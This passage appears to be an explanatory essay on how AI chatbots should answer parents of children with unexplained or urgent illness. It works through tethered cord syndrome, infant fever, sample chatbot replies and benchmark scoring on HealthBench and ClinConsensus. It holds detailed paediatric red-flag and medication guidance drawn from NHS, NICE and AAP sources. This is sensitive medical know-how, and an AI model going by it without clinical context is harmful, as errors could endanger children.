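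Reviewers disagree about what that trial found. Kurimoto (2025), in *Occult Tethered Cord Syndrome*, writes that surgery significantly improved incontinence. This is hard to believe, because the other two accounts, including the one by Xu and his colleagues, describe most of the differences as not significant. Xu and his colleagues' meta-analysis favours surgery, but they included children with spinal lipomas, fatty growths that usually do show on a scan, and counted at least one retrospective series as a randomised trial. A second trial, Weill Cornell's *Investigation of Surgical Sectioning of the Filum Terminale*, began in May 2022 with a target of 20 participants, which is probably too few to settle the question.

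In the meantime, some children have operations that may not help them. *Surgical Treatment of Tethered Cord Syndrome by Release of Filum Terminalis* (Lampros, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 5% to 15% for spinal fluid leaks and 5% to 50% for the cord becoming tethered again. AAPM&R gives an average complication rate of about 7.2%. These figures cover all kinds of tethered cord, and the complicated kinds have the worst outcomes. *Tethered Spinal Cord*, from the California children's hospital CHOC, tells parents to expect three to six hours of surgery and five to seven days in hospital, but the Cincinnati surgeon says cutting a simple tight filum takes about an hour.

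Listing each possible disease with the test that would settle it is harder for a chatbot when doctors disagree about what a normal result means. An MRI can confirm that a child has a tethered cord, but surgeons disagree about whether a normal MRI rules it out. If the scan is normal, the family can take the chatbot's suggestion to another surgeon, and may eventually find one who will operate.

### Eight wrong turns for each child found

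The numbers in this illustration are invented. Of 1,000 children with long unexplained symptoms, 20 have a rare disease. The model lists the right disease for 60% of those 20, and all of their families follow it up, so doctors diagnose 12 children. If 10% of the other 988 families pursue a wrong suggestion, that is about 99 families, or roughly eight for each child diagnosed.

The general formula is

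wrong pursuits per child found = p × (1 − f) ÷ f

where p is the share of the other families who pursue a wrong suggestion, and f is the share of all the children whom doctors find, here 2% × 60% = 1.2%. The result changes a great deal with the base rate and with p:

| Children with a rare disease | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33 | 167 | 500 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 7 | 33 | 100 |
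| 20 in 1,000 | 1.6 | 8 | 25 |
| 100 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5 |

Whether eight families is too many depends on how the two outcomes are weighed. If sparing one child years of untreated illness is worth putting 20 families through an unnecessary appointment, a blood test and some weeks of worry, then the list is worth giving at the starting values. It stops being worth giving if fewer than about eight children in 1,000 have a rare disease, or if more than about 24% of the other families pursue a wrong suggestion.

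The judgment also reverses if wrong pursuits often end badly. If five of the 99 led to a spinal operation on a child whose cord was not tethered, those five operations would matter far more than the other 94 appointments. At AAPM&R's average complication rate, the chance that at least one of the five children had a complication would be about one in three. Someone who thought finding one child with a rare disease was worth only five pursuits of this kind would reject the list at the starting values. They would accept it only if more than about 33 children in 1,000 had a rare disease, or if p were below about 6%.

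The starting base rate of 2% seems reasonable for children with long unexplained illness. According to *ZebraMap*, rare diseases together affect between 3.5% and 5.9% of people, although many of them already have a diagnosis. The base rate would be far lower if parents of children with ordinary constipation asked the same question. Nobody has measured p. The nearest figure comes from the Lurie Children's survey, in which one parent in eleven had put AI health advice above their own instincts. This suggests that the starting value of 10% isn't absurd.

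The 60% figure is probably too high for children whom specialists have already studied, as the Boston results suggest. If the model listed the right disease for only 20% of the children who had one, doctors would find four of them, with about 25 wrong diagnoses pursued for each child found. Someone who would accept up to 20 would then reach the opposite judgment.

However, some of the 99 families would have pursued a mistaken idea even without a chatbot, as Alex's did with the palate expander. If half would have pursued something equally mistaken, the list added only about four wrong pursuits for each child found.

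The same arithmetic is also a reason not to give a single diagnosis. In Barcelona, o1-preview put the right disease first about three-quarters as often as it put it in the top five. If that held here, a single diagnosis would find nine children instead of 12. If the same share of other families pursued a wrong diagnosis, there would be 11 wrong pursuits for each child found. A confident answer might well persuade more of those families, and if it doubled the share, there would be 22. For children whom several doctors have already seen, a single diagnosis would probably find even fewer, because it would often repeat what the doctors had said.

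### Why a feverish baby is different

Doctors want to examine any baby under three months old with a temperature of 38°C or more, even one who looks well. Most of these babies have a virus, but a few have a serious bacterial infection, which can be hard to recognise at that age and can kill quickly.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 of these babies have a serious bacterial infection and the rest have a virus (these numbers are also invented). A chatbot that gave only the most likely diagnosis would say "a virus" every time. It would be right in 95% of cases, which is an excellent score by the standards of the diagnostic studies, but it would miss the infection in all 50 babies who most needed treatment.

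If the chatbot sent every family to be seen immediately, there would be 19 unnecessary visits for each infection found. That is more than twice the ratio for the children with long illnesses, but few people would hesitate to accept it. An unnecessary visit means a bad night for the family and some tests for the baby, while a day's delay could be fatal. For the boy with two years of back pain, a day makes almost no difference, so his parents have time to consider a list.

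A list of possible diagnoses would add little for the feverish baby, even if all of them were correct, because they all lead to the same action. It could also do harm if a tired parent reads "viral infection" at the top and stops before reaching the advice to go to hospital. The chatbot should therefore say how urgently the child needs care before it lists anything.

The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) opens with a father whose toddler has had a fever for two days and is pulling at one ear. The chatbot begins its reply with what the child likely has. The guess may be good, but the father hasn't said whether the toddler is drinking normally or is hard to wake, and a doctor would want to know both before discussing the ear.

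How long a child has been ill is only a rough guide to which kind of answer to give. A tethered cord usually causes slow deterioration, but the Cincinnati surgeon describes patients who get worse suddenly after an injury. If a mother has been asking about her son's back pain for months and then mentions that he can't feel his foot, she needs the answer for an emergency.

### False reassurance

When a chatbot wrongly suggests a diagnosis, the parent usually acts on it, for example by booking an appointment, and the child is then seen by someone who can notice the mistake. When a chatbot wrongly reassures a parent, she stops seeking help, and the mistake stays hidden until the child's symptoms get worse. This is a good reason to count the two errors separately instead of grouping them as "wrong answers".

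In the illustration, a doctor can tell most of the 99 families that their suggestion was wrong. The eight children whose rare disease the model failed to list are worse off, because their parents may assume that a long, careful list covers everything serious, and no appointment is likely to correct them. Stating a single common diagnosis would mislead more parents, since "ordinary constipation" also implies that nothing worse is going on.

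Declining to answer may not avoid the problem. The mother of the boy with back pain has already heard from three doctors that nothing is wrong. If they have missed something, a refusal leaves their false reassurance uncorrected.

A false suggestion can also lead a family to stop searching because they think they have the answer. Patients in the EURORDIS survey who had been misdiagnosed waited 5.6 years on average for the right diagnosis, compared with 2.2 years for the others. Some of that gap arises because hard-to-recognise diseases cause both misdiagnosis and delay.

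### Does a doctor make wrong suggestions harmless?

The case for giving parents a list of possible diagnoses depends on a doctor ruling out the wrong ones. This works well for coeliac disease or an underactive thyroid, because a family doctor can order a blood test and a clear result usually settles the question. But the family needs a doctor who has time to see them, and the parent has to take the child.

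Hofmann saw a leading surgeon within two weeks, but many people who use chatbots for health have a harder time seeing a specialist. An Australian study reported by the German broadcaster DW found that people with low health literacy or from culturally and linguistically diverse communities were more likely to use ChatGPT for medical advice. The study doesn't show that these people lacked a doctor. But someone who struggles to understand health information will probably find it harder to get a referral and to explain what the chatbot suggested, and may be less able to recognise a poor suggestion without help.

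Even a family with a good doctor may get little of the doctor's attention. Hofmann's appointments had about four minutes left once the doctor was up to date, enough to spend about one minute on each disease in a list of four. In the illustration, 111 families bring a suggestion to a doctor, and 12 of the suggestions are right and 99 are wrong. At 20 minutes each, the families need 37 hours of appointments, which other patients can't have.

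Greater awareness of a diagnosis can increase the demand on specialists even if no more children are ill. According to MedPath, a registry of clinical trials, referrals of incontinent children to the neurosurgeons at one Canadian hospital rose from one or two a year to between 12 and 15. Doctors had become more aware that a tethered cord can cause incontinence, and some now suspected it in children with normal scans. Tethered cords themselves presumably hadn't become ten times as common. Those referrals came from urologists, who had first tried a year of medical treatment, whereas parents acting on a chatbot's list of possible diagnoses wouldn't screen cases this way.

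Nobody knows how many parents see a doctor after a chatbot has suggested a disease. Some will try a diet or a supplement at home first, especially if earlier doctors dismissed them. Others will see a doctor and then reject what they're told, as Joe Riley did.

It also matters which doctor the parent chooses. Deirdre and Chase Eschauzier had taken their daughter Lucky, who has Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, to many doctors without finding out what else was wrong, according to Brown University Health's *Keeping Lucky on the Move*. They knew other families whose children had both Ehlers-Danlos and tethered cord syndrome. Then they met Klinge, the first doctor to tell them she thought she could help. Klinge may have been right about Lucky, but a surgeon who doubted the occult form might have told her parents that her cord was fine.

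For a disease like this, a parent who keeps looking can find a respected surgeon on either side, so a doctor's agreement is much weaker evidence than a positive blood test. This is especially true if the family chose the doctor because of what they had read about the disease.

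## What should the answer to a parent contain?

A chatbot should first work out whether the child needs a doctor today. If not, it can ask for the facts it lacks, suggest a few possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and name the doctor or test that could settle the diagnosis. It should also give the parent a page to take to the appointment and explain what would make the problem urgent before then.

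### The parts and their order

The answer should cover red flags first, because the child may need emergency care before the conversation ends. The chatbot needs the child's age to recognise them. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, sorts signs of illness in feverish children under five into red, amber and green. A temperature of 38°C is a red sign in a baby under three months, and 39°C is an amber sign between three and six months. For older children, NICE tells clinicians not to judge how ill a child is by temperature alone.

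NICE also has rules for clinicians who can't examine the child, such as those on a phone line, whose position is nearly the same as a chatbot's. A child with a red sign should see a clinician in person within two hours. A child with an amber sign should also see one in person, but the clinician on the phone can judge how soon. A child with neither can stay at home if the parents know what to watch for. In a child who has been ill for years, most red flags are changes, such as a leg that has become weaker this week.

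The chatbot should then ask for missing facts, because parents often leave out what they don't know is important. It needs to know when each symptom began, whether it is getting worse, how the child is growing, what doctors found on examination and which tests they did. It should also ask which part of the body each scan covered, because a parent may say that "the MRI was normal" without realising that it showed only the head. Three or four questions that could change the advice are better than fifteen that a tired parent won't finish, and none should delay advice to go to hospital.

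For a long illness, a list of three to five conditions gives a doctor something to check without hiding the likely ones among unlikely ones. The list should include the findings against each condition as well as those for it, since a parent who reads only the matching symptoms will probably recognise her child in every entry.

The chatbot should state what information it lacks, as in "I can't separate these two without knowing her reflexes," so the parent knows what is missing and who could supply it. A general disclaimer such as "I'm an AI and may be wrong" applies to every answer, so it doesn't help the parent judge this one. The chatbot should also say when a condition is rare. Tethered cord syndrome, for example, affects about one child in 4,000, according to *Adult tethered cord syndrome associated with spina bifida occulta*.

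Naming a test is most useful if the answer also explains what the result could show. Surgeons disagree about whether a normal MRI rules out a tethered cord. *Tethered Cord Syndrome*, a case report on imaging, reports that some people with abnormal anatomy have no symptoms. A parent who learns this before the scan is less likely to treat either a normal or an abnormal result as final.

The one-page summary is meant to save time in the appointment. Hofmann used to spend most of that time bringing the doctor up to date. The summary should list the symptoms with dates, the examination findings, the medicines, and every test with the body part it covered. The chatbot's suggestions should go at the bottom, so the doctor can form a view before reading them. The parent should check the page against the original letters, because a chatbot can get a date or a result wrong.

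The answer should end by listing the changes in the child that would need urgent care before the appointment, which may be months away. NICE calls this a safety net, and it can also include a follow-up at a fixed time and place. Telling parents only to come back if they're worried is little help when they have already been worried for two years.

### A seven-year-old with a dragging leg

Suppose a father writes that his seven-year-old daughter has dragged her left leg for several months and has headaches and back pain. Her doctors think she has migraine and growing pains. Her only scan was an MRI of the head, which was normal. A good first reply might read:

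> The MRI was of her head, so it can't show whether something is wrong in her lower spine. A dragging leg with back pain needs a proper examination, and I'd ask for an appointment this week. She needs to go to an emergency department today if she can't pass urine, has started losing control of her bladder or bowels, feels numb around her bottom, or has a leg that is quickly getting weaker. She also needs to go today if she has a headache with repeated vomiting or is unusually drowsy. If none of that is happening, is the leg getting worse? Has she had more accidents, bladder infections or constipation than before? Did a doctor check her reflexes and the skin over her lower back, and what did they find?

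Suppose the father answers that the leg is slowly getting worse, that she is often constipated, and that he doesn't know about her reflexes. The chatbot could then give him this list:

| Possible cause | What fits | What doesn't fit or is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tethered spinal cord | Back pain, dragging leg, constipation | Doesn't usually cause headaches; rare |
| Chiari malformation, perhaps with fluid inside the spinal cord | Headaches, leg weakness | A head MRI often shows the malformation, but not fluid lower down |
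| A tumour or something else pressing on the spinal cord | Back pain with a leg that is getting worse | Uncommon, but a doctor needs to rule it out soon |
| A hip or leg problem, with separate migraines | Both are fairly common | A hip problem doesn't explain the back pain well |

The reply could continue:

> I can't tell which of these is right, and she may have more than one. I suggest asking her doctor, "Her leg is getting worse and her only MRI was of her head. Could a paediatric neurologist or neurosurgeon see her soon and decide whether she needs an MRI of her spine?" I can put her history on one page for the appointment. The emergency signs I listed still apply while you wait.

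The reflexes matter because a tethered cord affects the nerves at the bottom of the spinal cord. *Complex Closed Spinal Dysraphism Presenting As Cauda Equina Syndrome* advises doctors to look higher up if the child has stiff muscles or overactive reflexes. A scan of the lower back alone could miss a tumour higher up, so the question in the sample wording is about an MRI of her spine, and the specialist decides how much of it to scan.

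The girl could also have two of the conditions at once. According to *Decoding Chiari Malformation and Syringomyelia*, about 14% of people with the most common type of Chiari malformation also have tethered cord syndrome. A chatbot that looked for one disease to explain every symptom might dismiss tethered cord syndrome because it wouldn't explain the headaches.

Asking about the child's bladder helps in judging both the diagnosis and the urgency. *Filum terminale transection in pediatric tethered cord syndrome*, a study of 95 children, describes bladder trouble as a late symptom that can be an early sign of permanent damage. It affected 44% of the children with symptoms. In some of them, only a specialised bladder test could detect it, so a "no" from the father is weak evidence against a tethered cord.

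Gilmer told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that one leg may be longer than the other, or one foot may have a much higher arch, and that older patients sometimes need shoes in two sizes. These are good signs for a chatbot to ask about because a parent can check them at home in a minute.

### Three bad answers to the same father

A bare refusal would be "I can't give medical advice. Please see her paediatrician." The father has already taken her there. He will probably go back with the same story and hear again that the MRI was normal, perhaps without anyone pointing out that it covered only her head.

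The chatbot could instead tell him, "Your daughter has tethered cord syndrome and needs surgery." This might be right, and it would at least direct attention to her spine. But he would probably then look for a surgeon who treats that condition, and he might ask for a scan of only her lower back. If a tumour higher up were causing the weakness, the family could lose weeks.

A third chatbot might list twenty conditions in no particular order, from growing pains to leukaemia and multiple sclerosis. The right one may well be on the list, but the father would have to choose, and he would probably pick the most frightening or the most familiar. The doctor wouldn't have time to discuss them all, and the missing scan might not come up.

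### A six-week-old with a fever

A mother in England writes at 11 p.m. that her six-week-old son has a temperature of 38.3°C. His sister has a cold, and she asks whether he has caught it. The answer should be short:

> Your baby needs a medical assessment now, even if he seems well. Call NHS 111 straight away and tell them he is six weeks old and has a temperature of 38.3°C. If you can't get through quickly, take him to an emergency department. Call 999 if he is hard to wake, is struggling to breathe, has a fit, has blue, grey or blotchy skin, or has a rash that doesn't fade when you press a glass against it. Don't give him paracetamol or ibuprofen, and don't wait to see whether the fever goes down. Keep offering him feeds.

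The wording follows the NHS's *High temperature (fever) in children*, which tells parents to call 111 if a baby under three months has a temperature of 38°C or more. *Fever and Your Baby*, from the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), similarly tells parents of babies this young to call the paediatrician immediately at 38°C, even if the baby has no other symptoms.

This advice was still current in autumn 2026. The AAP updated its page for parents in September 2025. In England, NICE's *April 2025 exceptional surveillance of fever in under 5s* (2025) left the red, amber and green signs unchanged, and the only later changes NICE lists are new links.

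The AAP's guideline for doctors, *Evaluation and Management of Well-Appearing Febrile Infants 8 to 60 Days Old* (Pantell, Roberts and Adams, 2021), dates from August 2021. Such guidelines expire after five years unless the academy renews them, so a developer should check its status before using its details. The advice to parents doesn't depend on those details.

*Fever / High Temperature (Babies aged under 3 months)*, from Glasgow's health service, NHSGGC, allows one exception, for babies vaccinated in the past 48 hours. Those vaccines start at eight weeks, so the exception doesn't apply to this baby. If a chatbot told his mother that fevers are common after jabs, that would be true, but it could lead her to keep him at home.

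The chatbot shouldn't ask her to take his temperature again first. NICE tells clinicians to take a parent's report of fever seriously, and American and British guidance differ on how to measure it. The AAP prefers a rectal thermometer for young babies and advises against ear thermometers before six months, whereas NICE advises against routine rectal readings and accepts ear thermometers from four weeks. She also shouldn't give him fever medicine to see if it helps, because NICE warns that a drop in temperature afterward doesn't distinguish serious illness from mild.

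His sister's cold makes a virus more likely, but it doesn't rule out something worse. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Infant Fever* reports that more than 10% of young babies with a fever have a urinary tract infection, and a doctor needs a urine sample to find it. Meningitis is much rarer, but NICE notes that babies who have it often lack the classic signs, such as a stiff neck. The chatbot can explain this later, if the mother asks while waiting for the doctor.

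### Harder requests

**The parent rejects a diagnosis on weak grounds.** Suppose a hospital diagnosed a nine-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes a month ago. He has felt well since, so his mother thinks it was a virus and wants to stop his insulin. The chatbot should be blunt, because stopping could make him dangerously ill within days:

> We'd hope to see him feeling well on insulin, so this doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong. Please don't stop or reduce the insulin. Call his diabetes team today and ask them to go through the test results with you.

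The father of the girl with the dragging leg had a much better reason for doubt, because nobody had looked at her spine. A chatbot can ask whether a parent has found a similar gap, such as a missing test or a finding that the diagnosis doesn't explain. If the parent repeats their theory more firmly but adds no facts, the answer should stay the same.

**The parent wants treatment without a doctor.** A mother has leftover amoxicillin and asks how much to give her feverish three-year-old. The chatbot should advise her not to give it and explain why. NICE tells even doctors, unless they are paediatric specialists, not to prescribe oral antibiotics for a child whose fever has no apparent source. The chatbot can still help her make the child more comfortable. The NHS says parents can give paracetamol or ibuprofen to a distressed child if the medicine suits the child's age and health. It advises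 against ibuprofen for a child with chickenpox or dehydration, and against aspirin for anyone under 16. If the chatbot refused every question about medicine, the mother would have to guess at these limits.

If a parent uploads a scan, the chatbot shouldn't say it looks normal, because models have read children's X-rays poorly. It can ask for the written report, explain the terms and check which part of the body the scan covered. It can also suggest asking the specialist, "Have you looked at the images yourself, or only the report?" Hofmann urges other parents to check this.

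**The family has no access to care.** The advice for the six-week-old doesn't change, because no home treatment can replace an examination. In the United States, nearly all hospital emergency departments must assess anyone who comes in, whether or not they can pay, and many uninsured parents may not know this. For the girl with the dragging leg, the chatbot should start with the cheapest useful step, which is a visit to a family doctor or a nurse practitioner at a community clinic. Either can test her strength and reflexes and look at her lower back in a few minutes. Abnormal findings would make a specialist or an insurer more likely to agree to an MRI.

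When a family has no doctor to rule out wrong suggestions, a long list of possible conditions does more harm, so the chatbot should name fewer and concentrate on what the family can do and watch for. Letting the chatbot prescribe for these families, as some people would, is risky because they are also the least likely to get help if the treatment goes wrong.

### Scoring answers with HealthBench

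HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of answers like these. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI built the test with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 judges which criteria the reply meets. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

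Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The score for a reply is

score = points earned ÷ total of all the positive points

An invented set of criteria for the girl with the dragging leg might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Points out that the only MRI covered the head | +10 |
| Asks about bladder or bowel changes | +10 |
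| Says which changes need emergency care | +10 |
| Names a suitable specialist or test | +5 |
| Offers a summary for the appointment | +5 |
| States one diagnosis as certain | −10 |

The positive points total 40. A reply that pointed out the missing scan, named a specialist and offered a summary would score 50%, even though it left out both safety items. The list of twenty conditions would score 37.5% if it mentioned a neurologist and ended with a good paragraph on emergencies. None of these criteria deducts points for the lack of order that makes the list useless to the father, so the doctors who write them have to anticipate such faults.

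OpenAI published these scores, out of 100, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and corrected the figures for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard, 1,000 difficult cases | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus, the best-validated criteria | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional, questions from clinicians | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

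A long reply has more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the main test, it deducts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies.

The main score has hardly changed between these models, and OpenAI thinks the test is nearing the point where remaining differences are mostly noise. When the test launched in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 60 and GPT-4o scored 32. Astra scored 56.9 without the length adjustment, lower than o3, probably more because its replies were shorter or the testing changed than because its advice was worse.

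OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that competitors' models scored between 52.1 and 60.9 when OpenAI ran them on the benchmark. But *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark's 525 cases as clinicians' questions, so a high score doesn't show that a model can advise a frightened parent.

Averages can also hide rare but dangerous failures. HealthBench partly addresses this by also measuring a model's worst reply. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was about a third lower for 2025 models, and that they were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

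OpenAI has since reported improvement on both. In its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, with replies that other doctors wrote with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. They found fewer missed red flags and fewer failures to ask for context in the model's replies. OpenAI was testing its own product, and doctors don't normally work by writing chat replies, but the test measured two of the things that matter most to parents.

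In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) propose another way to stop partial answers from scoring well. They wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases and gave a reply no credit until it met ten, about the average for doctors' own replies. If one reply meets nine criteria and another meets 15, the two average 40% under ordinary scoring but 14% under this rule. The 11 models they tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria and scored 17.8% to 32.9% under the stricter rule.

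Even the stricter rule gives every criterion equal weight, so a reply could meet ten minor ones and still miss an emergency. For the six-week-old, a developer should fail any reply that doesn't start by telling the parent to get him assessed.

### Simulated parents and real ones

The parent's messages in HealthBench are written in advance. To test whether a chatbot asks good questions, a developer can instead have a second model play a parent who knows the whole case but reveals some facts only when asked. In the girl's case, the simulated father might mention "a normal MRI" but not say that it covered only her head unless the chatbot asked. The developer would record how many hidden facts the chatbot uncovered and whether its advice was right.

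Running each case twice, once with the important fact in the first message and once with it hidden, would separate two kinds of failure. If the advice is good only when the fact is in the first message, the chatbot needs to ask better questions. If the advice is bad both times, it fails to use the fact correctly even when given it.

Zheng and colleagues note that interactive tests have exposed incomplete history-taking that fixed questions can miss. In the health section of the Astra system card, OpenAI reports simulated conversations only on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Simulated conversations with parents of undiagnosed children would be a natural addition. Their main weakness is that they could overstate how well real parents would do. Simulated parents answer every question and don't give up when the baby cries, and simulated patients in the Oxford experiment did much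 better than real people.

Only a trial with real parents can show what they do after reading the answer. Researchers could randomly assign parents to a chatbot that follows this answer policy, an ordinary chatbot, or whatever they would normally use. The main result would be the share of parents who took the correct next step. Paediatricians would judge this without knowing which group a parent was in. For long illnesses, researchers would also need to follow the families for months and count both diagnoses and needless tests.

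A trial would need about 390 parents in each of two groups to detect a rise in correct next steps from 44% to 54%. That is feasible, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot was safe in emergencies, because if one child in 200 had an emergency, those 780 families would include about four. A developer would still need thousands of simulated emergencies and a way to find out about real harm after release.

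Doctors also disagree about which step is correct. Ramaswamy, who led the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, thinks any trained doctor would have sent the patient in one of the test's asthma scenarios to an emergency department, Medical Economics reports. The doctor who reviewed answers for the Australian repeat of the test was less sure. A trial should therefore have several paediatricians judge each case independently and report how often they disagreed.
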